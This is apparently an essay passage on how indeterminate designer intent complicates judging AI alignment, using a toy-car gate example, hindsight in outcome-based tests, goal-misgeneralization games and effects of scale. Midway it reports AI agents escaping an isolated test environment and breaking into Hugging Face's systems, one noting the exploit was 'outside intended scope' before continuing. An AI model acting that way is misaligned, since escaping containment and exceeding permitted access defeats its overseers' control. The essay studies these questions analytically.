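A label measures something only if there is already an answer for it to match. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives an example in which developers train a system to predict whether code is correct, using a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. They then test it on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. "Predict whether the code is correct" and "predict the engineer's label" fit the training data equally well but differ on the new code. The engineer's label there can be wrong because the code has a fault whether or not anyone sees it. An undecided designer's label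 for a toy car can't be wrong in this way, since the designer had no answer before giving it.

Test scores can change a lot as a result. Suppose a developer tests two gates on 100 vehicles. Ninety are settled cases, and each gate handles 88 of them correctly. The other ten are toys, and one gate admits all ten while the other admits five.

| | Toys labelled "admit" | Toys labelled "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
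| Gate that admits all ten toys | 98% | 88% |
| Gate that admits five of the ten | 93% | 93% |

Whoever labels the toys decides which gate scores higher. A more informative report on the gate that admits every toy would list 88 outputs as intended, 2 as unintended and 10 as neither. The other gate's score of 93% looks more stable, but if the designer wants all toys treated alike, that gate has made at least five mistakes on any completion of the designer's intent, and no fact determines which five they are.

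Großmann's warning against hindsight applies to such tests too. In his example, an AI system invents the transformer in 2000. Given the intentions and knowledge of the time, the invention would reasonably have counted as aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, a test based on outcomes would reclassify it as misaligned. It is also unclear how many years to wait before applying the test.

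Writing the labels before running the test prevents that kind of hindsight. It also stops a company from labelling the unfamiliar cases to match the outputs. But if training ended in March and the designer first decided about toys in April, a test in May can't show that training failed to convey the designer's intent about toys. It can show only that the gate doesn't meet the April standard, which is a good reason to retrain the gate but isn't evidence of goal misgeneralization.

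### Whether catastrophes are always excluded

The unsettled cases so far have been about toys, and it would be reassuring if indeterminate intent affected only minor matters. A participant in an online discussion made the best short argument that it does. People often have no specific intent about the details of a request. If they ask an AI system to cure illness, it might produce a drug with side effects that some would also call an illness, and people may disagree about how many are acceptable. But it should never kill everyone so that nobody is ill. In the terms used for the gate, several drugs are admissible, but killing everyone is unintended on every completion.

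Real misconduct can be just as clear. In July 2026, AI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published that August, calls their actions unintended. According to Großmann, one agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" before it decided to continue.

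Intent could exclude that particular attack without anyone having foreseen it. The agent's remark also shows that a system can recognise clear intent and still behave badly. So even if intent is settled in every catastrophic case, we can conclude only that indeterminate intent won't cause a catastrophe.

The argument about illness also depends on people agreeing that an outcome is a catastrophe. Suppose a system cures all illness by scanning everyone's brain, running the copies on computers and discarding the bodies. The patients survive and never fall ill again on one completion of "cure illness", but on another the system has killed everyone. The designer firmly opposes killing everyone, but may have no view that settles whether this counts as killing them.

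A designer wouldn't normally consider such a case, but capable systems can bring about unfamiliar situations themselves. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a game in which an agent earns one point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster hits it. It can also collect shields, which protect it and destroy any monster that runs into them. The researchers trained an agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step games. The agent often destroyed all the monsters, which left it in a situation it had hardly seen in training, and it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had seen monster-free worlds and didn't have this problem.

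In another game, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it got better at chopping, it cleared the forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the trees died out permanently. The results from both games show that a system's own skill can take it outside its training data. They aren't evidence of indeterminacy, because the designers' intent was settled in both cases.

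A designer could respond with a general wish that the system ask before making any irreversible change. On every completion, this would rule out the plan to copy brains, provided everyone agreed that the plan was irreversible. Dai has pointed out that reversibility depends on what people value. Replanting a cleared forest restores it for a timber merchant but perhaps not for someone who loved the old trees.

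Small unsettled choices can also add up. Suppose a medical AI system introduces 100 treatments over several years, each of which makes people sleep five minutes longer. A designer who wanted illness cured might accept or reject five extra minutes, so each treatment is "neither" when judged alone. Together they add more than eight hours of sleep a day. If the designer would never accept that, the whole series is unintended on every completion, but a reviewer who checks one treatment at a time won't find an error. If the total were two hours and the benefit were a world without cancer, even the series might be unsettled. Großmann warns that rare failures can accumulate into substantial risk when systems operate at large scale, but here a large change can accumulate without any individual failure.

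Scale also creates choices that individuals never face. In a comment on *Superintelligence 24* (KatjaGrace, 2015), a reading-group post about machine morality, Vaniver observed that people distinguish between driving into someone and failing to pull them out of a car's path. The distinction is much less clear for a designer who leaves out a safety feature that would reduce accidents. Forbidding all harm doesn't help, because doing nothing can also lead to harm. Vaniver concluded that an institution the size of Google has to make trade-offs that people may lack good intuitions about, and expected advanced AI systems to be in the same position.

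Suppose admitting toy cars causes one extra injury per park every thousand years. The designer of one gate can reasonably ignore that risk. But if 10,000 parks install the same gate, there will be about ten extra injuries a year, and a designer who has thought about only one park may have no view on whether the children's enjoyment is worth those injuries.
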